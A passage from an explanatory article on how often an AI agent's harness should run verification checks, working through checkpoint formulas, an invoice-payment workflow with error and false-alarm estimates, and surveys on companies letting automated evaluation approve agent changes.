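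The formula assumes that the check shows where the error began and that the harness can return to that point. If the check shows only that an error occurred somewhere in the last k steps, the agent has to redo all k. The second term then becomes rk, and the best interval falls to √(C/r), or about 14 steps.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give an exact version for this case. An attempt at k steps costs k + C and succeeds with probability (1 − r)ᵏ, so the total cost per step, including the work itself, is:

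total cost per step = (k + C) / (k(1 − r)ᵏ)

In the same example, the run costs least at 13 steps, where it costs 31% more than the work alone. At 20 steps it costs 34% more.

A test of the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where about 4.9% of steps went wrong. When a check was counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the intervals that required the least total work among those tested were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. But the checks made no mistakes, and error rates varied sharply between states of the chain. The prediction would probably be less accurate on an agent's real work, where checks also miss errors.

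### Saving a computation

In 1974, Young used the formula with the 2 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* to decide how often a computer should save its work in case of a crash. The machine in the example took 15 seconds to save and failed about once every 14.7 hours of running time, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes. Daly later refined the formula.

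In Young's analysis, the factor of one half arises because a crash destroys the work done since the last save, which is half an interval on average. In the agent's case, it comes from the work done after the error. Young also assumed that people notice a failure as soon as it happens. Silent errors violate this assumption, so the computer may save the damaged data.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) calculates the risk that an error spoils every saved copy on a supercomputer that keeps its last three. In its example, errors occur about every nine hours and are detected after 18 minutes on average. If saving takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk that an error has spoiled all three copies during a ten-day job is about 1 in 2,600. If saving takes only one minute, the best interval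 drops below 35 minutes and the risk rises to about 1 in 2, because the three copies cover much less time.

Their remedy is to check immediately before saving, so that at least one recent copy is known to be good. An agent's harness can likewise compare the databases first and save only if they match. When saving takes a lot of resources, the harness can run several checks between saves. This guarantee, too, holds only if the check detects every error.

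### When the formula doesn't apply

The formula counts only the steps that the agent has to redo, but redoing a step doesn't reverse a payment. If the agent pays an invoice every five steps and the harness checks every 20, the agent can make up to four wrong payments before the check. Every irreversible action therefore needs its own check beforehand, whatever the formula gives for the rest of the run.

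Waiting to run a check also saves no time if the check takes longer in proportion to the work it covers. Comparing 20 invoices with their purchase orders takes 20 times as long as comparing one, so the best time to compare each invoice is right after the agent enters it. Longer intervals save time only when each run of a check includes a fixed step, such as starting up a large test program.

### The invoice workflow from start to end

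*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes four places for verification: in the opening instructions, during the work, when the agent tries to finish, and in a separate critic. For invoices, most checks belong during the work, because payments go out before the agent finishes the month's work.

1. The agent reads an invoice. Code tests whether net amount plus VAT equals the total, whether the VAT number belongs to the named supplier, and whether the due date is possible.
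2. Before the entry, a gate looks for the same supplier and invoice number in the ledger.
3. Before the payment, code compares the supplier, amount and payment terms with the purchase order, then marks the order as billed.
4. After the payment, code reads the bank's list of payments, and reads it again at the end of the day to catch duplicates that arrived late.

The table divides the month's 20 errors into five kinds and gives each kind two checks. All its numbers are assumed.

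| Kind of error | Errors a month | First check and share missed | Second check and share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 8 | Net plus VAT, 30% | Purchase order, 10% |
| Wrong supplier | 4 | VAT number, 20% | Purchase order, 10% |
| Wrong due date | 3 | Possible date, 60% | Payment terms, 20% |
| Invoice entered twice | 3 | Gate, 10% | Order already billed, 20% |
| Payment missing or made twice | 2 | Bank's list, 10% | Bank's list at end of day, 20% |

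If the checks miss errors independently, 3% (30% × 10%) of the 8 wrong amounts pass both, or 0.24 a month. But some invoices are hard for both checks. A repair bill may give only a total and have no purchase order, so neither check can test its amount. The middle column below uses the joint-miss formula with a correlation of 0.3 between the misses, about what Song found for reviews by two models. The last column assumes the better check catches every error the other catches.

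| Silent errors left a month | Independent misses | Correlation 0.3 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Wrong supplier | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Wrong due date | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Invoice entered twice | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Payment missing or made twice | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.78 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

If the checks miss some of the same errors, about 1.6 silent errors a month get through, twice the 0.8 expected if their misses are independent. The silent error rate is 0.16% with overlapping misses and 0.08% with independent ones, compared with 2% for a workflow with no checks.

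### Alarms and hours

This example assumes that correct items set off 27 false alarms a month: 8 from the tests on the agent's reading, 1 from the gate, 15 from the purchase orders and 3 from the bank's list. Partial deliveries cause many of the 15. If the harness combines alarms about the same error, the clerk receives about 46 alarms a month when the checks miss errors independently and about 45 when their misses overlap. The clerk can't tell from such similar totals whether the misses overlap, so the department has to plant errors to find out.

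The clerk's own mistakes can matter more than the overlap. The overlapping checks flag 18.4 errors. If we assume the clerk mistakenly approves 5% of these, another 0.9 get through, for a total of 2.5. At 20%, the total is 5.3.

At an assumed three minutes each, 46 alarms take 2.3 hours a month. If the checks take 80 hours to build, last two years and need two hours of maintenance a month, building and maintaining them adds 5.3 hours a month, for a total of 7.6. The checks make no model calls. About 24 correct invoices wait for the clerk before payment, which does little harm if the agent enters them well before they are due.

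Comparing all 1,000 entries with suppliers' statements by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take 8.3 hours, plus almost an hour to correct the errors found. The automatic checks therefore save little time at this volume. With 10,000 invoices a month and the same rates, the manual comparison would take about 92 hours, including corrections. The automatic checks would take about 28, because the engineering work stays the same.

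### What each check adds

A check's detection rate can overstate its value in a workflow that already has other checks. On these assumptions, the purchase order check alone would expose 15.6 of the 18 entry errors. After the other checks have run, 5.3 entry errors remain, and the purchase order check exposes 3.8 of them if the checks tend to miss the same errors. The clerk then spends about 15 minutes per additional error found, including time spent on the 15 false alarms.

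The tests on the agent's reading look worse by this measure. If the department removed them, the check against purchase orders would catch most of the same errors, and only about 0.5 more would get through each month. The tests raise 8 false alarms, so the clerk spends almost an hour for each additional error they catch.

The harness can change this result by having the agent reread any invoice that fails a test and calling the clerk only if it fails again, as an invoice with an unusual discount might. These tests catch 10 errors a month. Assuming a second reading corrected all of them, the clerk would save 30 minutes, slightly more than the 24 minutes the false alarms take.

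### Letting checks approve changes alone

In this design, about 950 of the 1,000 payments go out without human review because automatic checks found nothing wrong. Companies face a similar choice about whether to rely on automatic checks alone when agents change live software.

In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports two surveys by the news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents already allowed some production changes based on automated evaluation alone or were building towards it, and in August the share was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

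The August survey had 140 respondents, and 16% of them worked at organizations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on only about 118 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. But the two surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so part of the drop may come from differences in who answered. A larger share of August respondents had the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), though the drop also appears within that group, from 88% to 61%.

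The surveys don't establish why the answers changed, but bad experience is a plausible reason. Among the August respondents whose organizations test agents or AI features before release, 61% said that at least one had passed testing and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. In an earlier round of the survey, quoted by Machine Learning Times, only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, although two thirds already let it approve changes or were working towards that.
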